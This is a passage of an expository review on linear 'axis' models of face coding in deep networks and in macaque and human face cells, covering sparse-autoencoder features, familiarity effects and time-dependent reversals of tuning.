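The 150 components for identity already suggest that 50 numbers are too few for photographs. The correlations between units allow a rough calculation of the limit. Parde and colleagues found that 95 percent of the correlations between pairs of units were smaller than 0.17 in either direction. If the correlations follow a bell curve around zero, their average square is about 0.0075. After rescaling every unit to a variance of 1, the variances along the 512 principal components add up to 512, and the squares of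 those variances add up to

512 + 512 × 511 × 0.0075 ≈ 2,474.

The 50 largest variances can then add up to at most √(50 × 2,474) ≈ 352, which is 69 percent of 512. On this estimate, no set of 50 numbers could linearly explain more than 69 percent of the variance in the average unit's responses to these photographs. The numbers of an AAM would presumably explain less, since they were not chosen to fit this network.

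Dong and colleagues left out the background, hair and neck because they regard these as unrelated to identity. The AAM's 25 appearance components can describe broad patterns of light and dark, but not fine detail such as individual wrinkles or stubble. Landmarks record an open mouth or raised eyebrows, but the model retains such changes only to the extent that its 25 shape components capture them.

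The 2019 experiments provide little evidence about expression, because the Multi-PIE faces were all neutral and Dong and colleagues did not analyse expression separately in LFW and MegaFace.

They also did not measure how well the linear model predicts responses to the original photographs. Image style can matter a great deal. When Wang and colleagues converted their photographs into cartoons or two-tone pictures, a classifier using VGG-Face's responses told the people apart less accurately.

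Dong and colleagues themselves name three limits to their result:

- **Other face spaces.** They tested only the AAM.
- **Other objects.** Faces all have the same parts in roughly the same arrangement, whereas chairs and cars do not, so it is unclear what a similar list of numbers for objects in general would contain.
- **Adversarial images.** Someone can alter an image so slightly that people barely notice and still change a network's answer. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the linear relation would survive this.

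The linear fit would probably fail on images altered to defeat it. A small change spread over many pixels can leave the landmarks and the 25 broad appearance patterns almost untouched. The face vector and the linear model's prediction then stay nearly the same, however much the network's responses change. The linear relation can therefore hold only for ordinary images.

### Breaking embeddings into features

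The experiments on VGG-Face and other networks of its time are earlier work. Most recent studies look for directions or features in the embedding itself, without choosing a face space first.

Plesh, Križaj and colleagues, in *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, blended the eyes, nose or lower face of one person into photographs of others and applied PCA to the changes this caused in the embeddings of three networks. When they moved an embedding along some of these directions and turned the result back into a picture, mainly the chosen part of the face changed. They also used labelled photographs to find directions for head angle, lighting and expression, and report that these worked consistently across people. These results support a partly linear code, although the evidence is largely visual and depends on the network that generated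 the pictures.

Sparse autoencoders, the networks that Todorov and colleagues used to edit embeddings, find features without labels. They approximate an embedding **x** as

**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *zₙ***d***ₙ*.

Each **d** is a fixed direction, and each *z* is the strength of one feature in the photograph. There are many more features than units in the embedding, but training forces most strengths to be zero for any one face.

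In *FaceMINT*, Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2025) trained several such autoencoders, each with 65,536 features, on embeddings from the convolutional network AdaFace and the transformer SwinFace. To see what a feature represented, they looked at the photographs that activated it most. Some features responded to infants, baseball caps, eyeglasses, beards, headdresses or an obstructed mouth. They then edited photographs to remove the supposed cause and measured the feature again. The last column compares the embeddings before and after the edit, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

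| Feature | Edit | Strength before | Strength after | Similarity of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older men with beards | Beard removed | 1.67 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Bald white men | Hair added | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Baseball caps | Cap removed | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Eyeglasses | Glasses removed | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.88 |
| Bindi (a dot worn on the forehead) | Dot removed | 1.73 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

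When editing removed a feature's supposed cause from a photograph, the feature mostly disappeared too, so the labels seem accurate. The networks would still have matched the edited photographs to the originals, but the embeddings had moved a long way. A similarity of 0.68 corresponds to an angle of 47 degrees. The samples were small, with 62 pairs of photographs for the bindi and 16 for each of the others, and editing may have altered other details. Still, the results suggest that things an AAM face cannot show, such as a cap or a full head of hair, strongly affect the embedding.

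These were among the clearest features. Rot and colleagues examined 200 from each autoencoder and named 16. For 11 of these, they asked 89 people to describe what the photographs had in common. More than 88 percent gave an answer similar to the researchers' for each of seven features, compared with between 17 and 25 percent for squinting, red cheeks and large foreheads. Those three are differences of degree in shape or colour, the kind of variation a face vector describes. People may find such features harder to name than a cap, even if the network encodes them just as precisely.

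The same problem may affect features that were active in more than a tenth of all photographs. Rot and colleagues found no pattern in most of the ones they examined, but some could still be axes along which every face varies.

The number of features needed for each face is a better guide to how many dimensions the code has than the total number of features, which the researchers choose. Todorov and colleagues used 8,192 features, of which about 32 were active for a typical face. Their approximations had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.83 with the original embeddings, which, when squared, means the features recovered between 59 and 69 percent of the embedding's squared length. Rot and colleagues reconstructed the embeddings almost perfectly, but needed between 200 and 941 active features per face. An embedding has only 512 numbers, so using the larger numbers of features hardly simplifies it.

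The part that 32 features miss may matter little for recognition. Todorov and colleagues pushed LFW embeddings a long way along each of their 8,192 directions in turn. Before the change, the four networks wrongly rejected 0.20 to 0.33 percent of matching pairs. With the match threshold held fixed, the worst direction raised this to 0.73 percent. An embedding can thus vary considerably without changing the identity the network assigns, which fits the earlier finding that removing the nonlinear part of the responses barely affected verification.

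Sparse features partly fit a linear account, because each feature adds a fixed direction to the embedding, just as each entry of a face vector does in the linear model. But a face vector describes every face with the same 50 numbers, while a sparse autoencoder uses a different small set of features for each face. A face vector suits properties that all faces have to some degree, such as width and skin tone, while sparse features are better suited to caps, beards and glasses, which are absent from most photographs but have a large effect when they appear. A short face vector could therefore predict much of the response to bare, frontal faces and still do poorly on everyday photographs.

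## Where a single fixed axis fails in the monkey

In networks, a linear fit is imperfect because units respond nonlinearly to the face vector or respond to details that the vector omits. Two studies of macaque face cells found a different problem. The cells still had preferred axes, but a cell's axis depended on whether the monkey knew the face and on how long ago the face had appeared. Doris Tsao, a co-author of the original axis study, also co-wrote both of these.

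### Familiar faces leave the axis

She et al. asked how cells that encode the features of a face could also store a memory of it. They recorded from AM and two other face patches: PR, in the perirhinal cortex, a region important for visual memory, and TP, near the tip of the temporal lobe.

They mapped each cell's axis with 1,000 unfamiliar monkey faces from a 120-dimensional face space and mixed in 36 familiar faces. Some of the familiar faces belonged to monkeys that the animals dealt with every day, and the animals had seen the others daily in pictures and videos for at least a month. When a familiar and an unfamiliar face appeared side by side, the animals looked longer at the unfamiliar one, so they could evidently tell which faces they knew.

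Thirty-six faces are too few to estimate 120 weights, so She and colleagues used only the first ten shape and ten appearance dimensions to compare axes. An axis estimated from so few faces is still unreliable, and would differ from the cell's main axis even if the cell had the same axis for all faces. They therefore set aside 36 unfamiliar faces, estimated the main axis from the other 964, and compared it with an axis estimated from the 36 familiar faces and another from the 36 unfamiliar faces they had set aside. They compared axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for axes that point the same way, 0 for axes at right angles and −1 for opposite axes.

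At first, the axes for familiar and unfamiliar faces were equally close to the main axis. In AM, the familiar axis began to diverge about 105 milliseconds after the face appeared, 10 or 20 milliseconds after the average response rose above its resting level. In PR, the divergence began at least 50 milliseconds later than in AM, and in TP it was much weaker.

The cells still encoded familiar faces along an axis. With 36 faces of each kind, an axis fitted to familiar faces predicted responses to familiar faces as well as an axis fitted to unfamiliar faces predicted responses to unfamiliar ones.

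### Why a change of gain cannot explain it

Attention or repeated exposure can make a cell respond more strongly or more weakly to everything. Such a change of gain multiplies the response by a constant *g*:

*g*(**c**·**f** + *c*₀) = (*g***c**)·**f** + *gc*₀.

The new axis, *g***c**, is longer or shorter than **c** but points the same way, so its cosine similarity with the old one is 1. More generally, applying any steadily rising curve to the responses keeps them in the same order. Suppose that unfamiliar faces at −1, 0 and 1 on a cell's axis evoke 6, 10 and 14 spikes. Halving the gain gives 3, 5 and 7. If familiar faces at the same positions evoke 5, 12 and 7 spikes, no change of gain or steadily rising curve could produce this pattern, because the middle face now evokes the most spikes. She and her colleagues often found that the familiar faces evoking the strongest responses lay somewhere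 in the middle of the axis.

They also tested the explanation directly by replacing the familiar faces with 36 low-contrast faces, which should reduce the gain without affecting the order. The axes did not change significantly. The divergence between familiar and unfamiliar faces also remained when they compared 30 of each, matched on the distribution of every feature.

The gain was a poor sign of familiarity. Familiar faces evoked weaker responses on average when about two thirds of the images were familiar, but stronger ones when only 36 of 1,036 were, perhaps because the monkeys did not expect them. The change of axis was the same in both experiments.

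### What familiarity does to a decoder

She and colleagues trained a linear decoder on the responses to unfamiliar faces and applied it to familiar ones. It recovered the features of familiar faces well early in the response but poorly late in the response, because by then its weights no longer matched the cells' axes. A brain area that used one set of weights to read faces from these cells would also read familiar faces poorly, unless it used only the early spikes.

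Familiarity also had an earlier effect in AM. From 95 milliseconds, a decoder could distinguish familiar from unfamiliar faces, although the cells' axes were still the same for both. Familiarity raised the responses of some cells and lowered those of others by an amount that did not depend on the face's features. A linear model can capture this shift if the face vector includes one more number, 1 for familiar faces and 0 for unfamiliar ones. To capture the later change of axis, the model would also need the product of that number and each feature.

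The late change in AM does not seem to come from PR, which sends AM strong feedback. When She and colleagues silenced PR with a drug, many AM cells changed their firing rates, but the axes for familiar and unfamiliar faces still diverged. The axes also diverged in ML, so the change is not confined to the patches closest to the brain's memory structures.

She and her colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the change increases the number of faces that can be remembered. In theory, if a recurrent network uses a purely linear code, the number of faces it can store grows only with the number of dimensions in the face space. Slight nonlinear distortions let that number grow with the number of neurons instead.

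### A switch about 100 milliseconds after a face appears

Shi and colleagues found a more drastic change when monkeys viewed ordinary photographs of human faces. The monkeys saw 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects for 150 milliseconds each. Most of the results came from one monkey, in which the team recorded 310 visually responsive cells in ML and 153 in AM. Recordings from two other monkeys gave similar results.

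The coordinates for both faces and objects came from AlexNet's fc6 layer, which has 4,096 units. Shi and colleagues ran principal component analysis on the layer's responses to 1,292 objects and 100 faces and kept 60 components, which captured 81 percent of the variance in responses to objects and 62 percent in responses to faces.

To follow a cell's axis over time, they averaged its firing in a 20-millisecond window after each face appeared and regressed that average on the 60 numbers. The weights gave the cell's face axis for that window, and the same regression for objects gave its object axis. They then slid the window along the response and repeated both fits. The main analysis covered 151 ML cells that preferred faces and whose responses to new faces and new objects the linear model could predict to some extent. These were about a quarter of the units recorded there, so the results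 describe only cells that an axis model fits.

Between 50 and 100 milliseconds, the face and object axes pointed in similar directions, towards the part of the space where faces lie. Soon afterwards, the face axis reversed along the first two dimensions, so a cell that had responded most to one set of faces now responded least to them. The object axis hardly moved after 60 milliseconds. Shi and colleagues found a clear reversal in 62 percent of ML cells and 57 percent of AM cells, where it came later. The cells changed together, in less than 20 milliseconds.

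To examine the differences between faces more closely, Shi and colleagues built another set of 60 coordinates from faces alone. On the first few dimensions, the weights at 120 to 140 milliseconds tended to have the opposite sign from those at 80 to 100 milliseconds. On dimensions 6 to 60, the early weights did not persist either, and cells became sensitive to features that had not affected them before. One cell, for example, began to distinguish faces with close-set eyes, a sharp chin and a light complexion from faces with the opposite features. The new axes then stayed much the same until at least 180 milliseconds.

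The population's responses also became more varied. It took 79 principal components to explain 90 percent of their variance in the early window and 91 in the later one. Noisier responses would also have raised that number, so the change in the weights is better evidence of new tuning.

### Decoders that work only in their own time window

A decoder trained before the switch should fail after it. If a cell's early response is **c**·**f** and its late response is −**c**·**f**, a decoder trained on the early response will decode the late response as −**f**, the face on the opposite side of the average.

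Shi and colleagues trained linear decoders on cells from both patches and used a generator network to draw the decoded faces. Decoders trained and tested on late responses gave reasonable likenesses. Those trained and tested on early responses did worse, and those trained on one time window and tested on the other failed completely.

Early responses gave the best reconstructions when the decoder used only a few cells, but late responses were better when it used more. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the cells' axes becoming more varied over time. Early on, most cells encode the same few dimensions, which account for much of the difference between faces but leave out the details. Later, each cell adds different information, which helps only if the decoder has enough cells. A simulation with those properties produced the same crossover. Each window's score was the share of faces for which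 its reconstruction was the closest of the three (early, late and combined), so the scores rank the windows but do not measure how accurately any of them identifies a person.

In a separate test with 2,000 AAM faces, Shi and colleagues restricted the first five shape and first five appearance dimensions to five fixed combinations, with 400 faces for each, and let the other 40 dimensions vary. The cells' late responses still separated individual faces better than their early ones, so the improvement did not depend only on the broadest differences between faces.

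### How one axis can fit a response that has two

These findings may seem to contradict the earlier monkey experiments, in which one axis per cell predicted most of the response. They need not, because those experiments added up all the spikes between 50 and 300 milliseconds. Suppose that the response in each time window *t* is exactly linear, *r*ₜ = **c**ₜ·**f** + *b*ₜ. The total is then

Σ *r*ₜ = (Σ **c**ₜ)·**f** + Σ *b*ₜ,

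which is also exactly linear, however much the axis moves from one window to the next.

A hypothetical cell responds to skin tone *s* and eye spacing *w*, both measured as differences from the average face. Its early response is 5 + *s*, and its late response is 5 − 0.5*s* + *w*.

| Face (*s*, *w*) | Early spikes | Late spikes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| (2, 0) | 7 | 4 | 11 |
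| (0, 2) | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| (2, −1) | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The total is 10 + 0.5*s* + *w*, so an experimenter who counted only total spikes would find a single axis that fits perfectly. The first and last faces both evoke ten spikes, but the cell fires more to one face at one time and more to the other at another, and these differences cancel in the total. The experimenter would therefore wrongly conclude that the two faces differ only in the cell's null space. An axis fitted to total spikes describes the total accurately but is a poor guide to the cell's response at any one moment.

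Averaging over time can also discard information about objects. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026), in *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, recorded electrical signals from IT cortex while two monkeys viewed 1,000 photographs from 100 categories. In the monkey they describe in most detail, a linear decoder identified the category in 24.6 percent of cases from activity averaged between 70 and 170 milliseconds. A small recurrent network that received 20 successive snapshots reached 42.5 percent. The same network reached only 25.4 percent when it received just the average, so its greater complexity does not explain the gain. The snapshots covered a longer period than the average, but scrambling their order during training cut accuracy to 30 percent, which shows that the order mattered.

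### Could something simpler mimic the switch?

A change in a cell's axis over time is stronger evidence of a change of code than a difference between its axes for faces and objects. A fixed nonlinear response can produce different axes for faces and objects because faces occupy a small region of object space. For example, if a cell's response peaks at 3 on some dimension, it rises across objects that lie between −2 and 2 and falls across faces that lie between 3 and 5. But a fixed response cannot rise across a set of faces at 90 milliseconds and fall across the same faces at 130 milliseconds.

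Shi and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **The fitting method.** They repeated the comparison of face and object axes on the 126 most face-selective units in AlexNet's fc6 layer. These units are almost linear in the 60 coordinates, since the coordinates come from the same layer. Their face and object axes were correlated, as they should be for units with a single axis.
- **Strong responses.** The 100 most effective non-face images evoked 29 percent more firing than the 100 least effective faces, but only the faces caused the axis to change.
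- **Late responses to weak stimuli.** If the least preferred faces simply took longer to evoke a response, they could dominate the late window and make the tuning look reversed. The axis still reversed when the analysis covered only the half of the faces to which each cell had responded most strongly at first.
- **Fatigue.** Raising the firing threshold of simulated cells, as adaptation might do after a burst of spikes, left their axes almost unchanged.
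- **AlexNet's coordinates.** A face space built from a ResNet-50 network trained to recognise faces gave similar results.

The AlexNet check shows that the method does not produce different axes for units that have only one. Units in other layers or networks may not have a single axis for faces and objects together, because they can respond nonlinearly to these coordinates.

### One code for all objects, or a special one for faces?

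Researchers disagree about whether face cells use features that apply to any object or features specific to faces. Vinken, Prince and colleagues argue for a general code in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*. They recorded how cells in and around macaque face patches responded to hundreds of objects, and found that a cell's responses to objects other than faces predicted how strongly it preferred faces. The prediction used features from networks trained on objects in general; colour and simple shape were not enough. On this view, each cell has a direction in a general object space, and a face cell is one whose direction points towards faces.

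Shi and colleagues' object axes fit that description, since nearly all of them pointed towards the faces. A cell's preference for faces could therefore have been predicted from its responses to objects alone. But over the whole response, the object axis explained none of the variation in a cell's responses to different faces. A general code thus accounts well for why a cell responds more to faces than to other things, and a face-specific code for how its responses differ from one face to another. According to Shi and colleagues, Vinken and colleagues did not analyse how tuning changes over time.

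Later support for a general code mostly concerns the preference for faces. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* examined responses to objects in which people see a face, such as a belt with two dark holes. The cells' preference for these images came mainly from individual parts, and a model fitted to images without real or illusory faces could predict it. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that such images changed the axis only weakly. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, models of a human brain area that prefers faces still responded more strongly to faces after training on images that contained none. Neither result explains how cells distinguish individuals.

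Shi and colleagues interpret the switch as a move from detecting a face to identifying it. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), the psychologist Shahab Bakhtiari suggests that the rival theories describe the same cells at different moments. Another psychologist, Johannes Fahrenfort, accepts the switch but doubts Shi and colleagues' interpretation, since the switch could equally reflect a change in how the brain organises the image or in conscious experience. The monkeys only had to look at a spot, so the experiment provides no behavioural evidence for choosing between these interpretations. The improvement in decoding does show that late responses are more useful for telling faces apart, though the monkey may not use them that way.

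### What makes the axis reverse

The leading candidate is recurrence, in which the output of cells feeds back to cells in the same area or an earlier one. Shi and colleagues favour a local form called lateral inhibition, in which cells suppress one another. They built a network of 100 units whose activity **h** changes from step to step according to

**h**ₜ = tanh(**x**ₜ + W**h**ₜ₋₁).

Here **x** is the input, W holds the connections between the units, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that limits their activity. The curve is nearly straight for small inputs, so the first response is about **x** and the second about **x** + W**x**. The second is the reverse of the first if W**x** = −2**x**, which means the units that receive the most input also receive the most inhibition. Shi and colleagues trained the network to produce this reversal. Its success shows that inhibition can reverse an axis, but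 not that this happens in the face patches.

They also argue against long-range feedback from AM, because AM reverses later than ML, so ML cannot be copying AM's reversal. This does not entirely rule out a signal from AM's initial response, which begins at about 85 to 95 milliseconds in She and colleagues' recordings, but such a signal would have very little time to cause ML's reversal. Tsao told The Transmitter that early findings favour local circuits but that her team does not have "clinching evidence".

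A rival explanation came from an earlier experiment, *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* (Issa, Cadieu and DiCarlo, 2018), in which monkeys saw faces with their parts in normal or abnormal positions, such as a single eye in the middle. The researchers chose 21 images that evoked almost equally strong early responses in the posterior face patch. Within about 30 milliseconds, many cells in the posterior and middle patches came to respond more to the abnormal faces, while cells in the anterior patches responded more to the normal ones.

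Models based on prediction errors reproduced this pattern, but models with adaptation, lateral inhibition or normalisation (scaling each response by the activity of neighbouring cells) did not. In the prediction-error models, a higher area predicts the parts of a normal face, and cells in the lower area respond to errors in that prediction.

In both accounts, a cell's preference can reverse soon after it first responds, but the accounts differ about the top of the hierarchy. Issa and colleagues expected the highest stage to keep its preference for normal faces, and it did, whereas more than half of the AM cells in Shi and colleagues' experiment reversed their preference. But Shi and colleagues compared normal faces with one another, so an AM cell could reverse its order of preference among them and still prefer all of them to a face with one eye. So neither experiment rules out the other's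 explanation.

### Recurrent networks

Each unit in a feedforward network gives one response per image, so it can match a cell's total spike count or its firing in one chosen window, but it cannot prefer one face at first and another later. All the networks in Dong and colleagues' comparison were feedforward and had this limit.

Different network layers could model different moments. Anthes and colleagues found some support for this in the signals that IT cortex receives from V4, an earlier visual area. V4 activity at 46 milliseconds helped predict IT activity at 74 milliseconds, and V4 activity at 80 helped predict IT activity at 120. The earlier transfer resembled the early layers of an object-recognition network, and the later one resembled its late layers. But this approach uses different units to represent the same cell at different times, so it describes the switch without explaining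 it.

In a recurrent network, each unit also receives the previous activity of other units in its layer, so its response can change while the image stays the same. In *Recurrent models optimized for face recognition exhibit dynamic representational signatures*, Adeli and Kriegeskorte (2024) trained four-layer networks of this kind to identify faces, to recognise objects, or both. Each network ran for eight steps, and the image reached the last layer at the third step. In networks trained on faces, the last layer first separated faces from objects and only later separated one person from another. Networks trained only on objects never reached the later stage. The researchers matched the number of training images, so the difference probably came from the task or the kind of images.

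In *Capturing the representational dynamics of face perception in deep recurrent neural networks*, Adeli, King and Kriegeskorte (2025) then measured face and object axes for single units in the last layer. The alignment between the two axes changed from step to step, much as it does in the monkey. This result is the closest match to the switch so far, and it is more informative than the inhibition model because nobody trained the network to change its axes. Their conference abstract does not report how many units changed or whether any reversed.

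In *Recurrent processing reshapes tuning over time in deep neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Adeli and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a six-layer network trained to identify faces. Units in its deeper layers changed their tuning as processing went on. Some went from responding to many faces to responding to a few, and the part of the face that drove a unit could change, for example from the eyes to the mouth. The resemblance to the monkey is only partial, because the network's responses to objects became less distinctive over the same steps, while the monkey's object axes stayed almost fixed.

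*Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) tested how well several kinds of network predict IT responses to natural videos. Feedforward networks predicted the responses well from about 90 to 180 milliseconds but much less well from 480 to 570, and recurrent networks did no better. Networks trained on video predicted the late responses slightly better. This result is not direct evidence against the face models, because the late responses come well after the switch in the face patches and the stimuli were moving. It does show that adding a few recurrent connections is not enough to reproduce everything that IT cells do over time.

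### Axes in the human brain

In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 500 photographs of objects, animals and people to 14 patients who had electrodes implanted in their brains to treat neurological conditions. They measured high-frequency activity at each electrode, which reflects the combined firing of many nearby neurons, and used regression to predict this activity from the features of a pre-trained network.

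Axis coding appeared at 41 percent of visually responsive electrode sites in the left fusiform gyrus and 44 percent in the right. This part of the lower temporal lobe includes face-selective areas. The most common axis ran from natural to artificial objects. Axis coding was rare in the amygdala and hippocampus, where neurons instead responded to groups of objects that lay close together in a space built from the axes.

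Each site pools many neurons, and the sum of many linear responses is also linear, so these recordings cannot show how many axes the individual neurons have. *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects* used more direct, single-neuron recordings and found that about 80 percent of visually responsive neurons in the human ventral temporal cortex, which includes the fusiform gyrus, used an axis code for objects. Both studies extend axis coding from monkeys to people, but for objects in general. It is not yet known whether human neurons also change their axes when they respond to a face.
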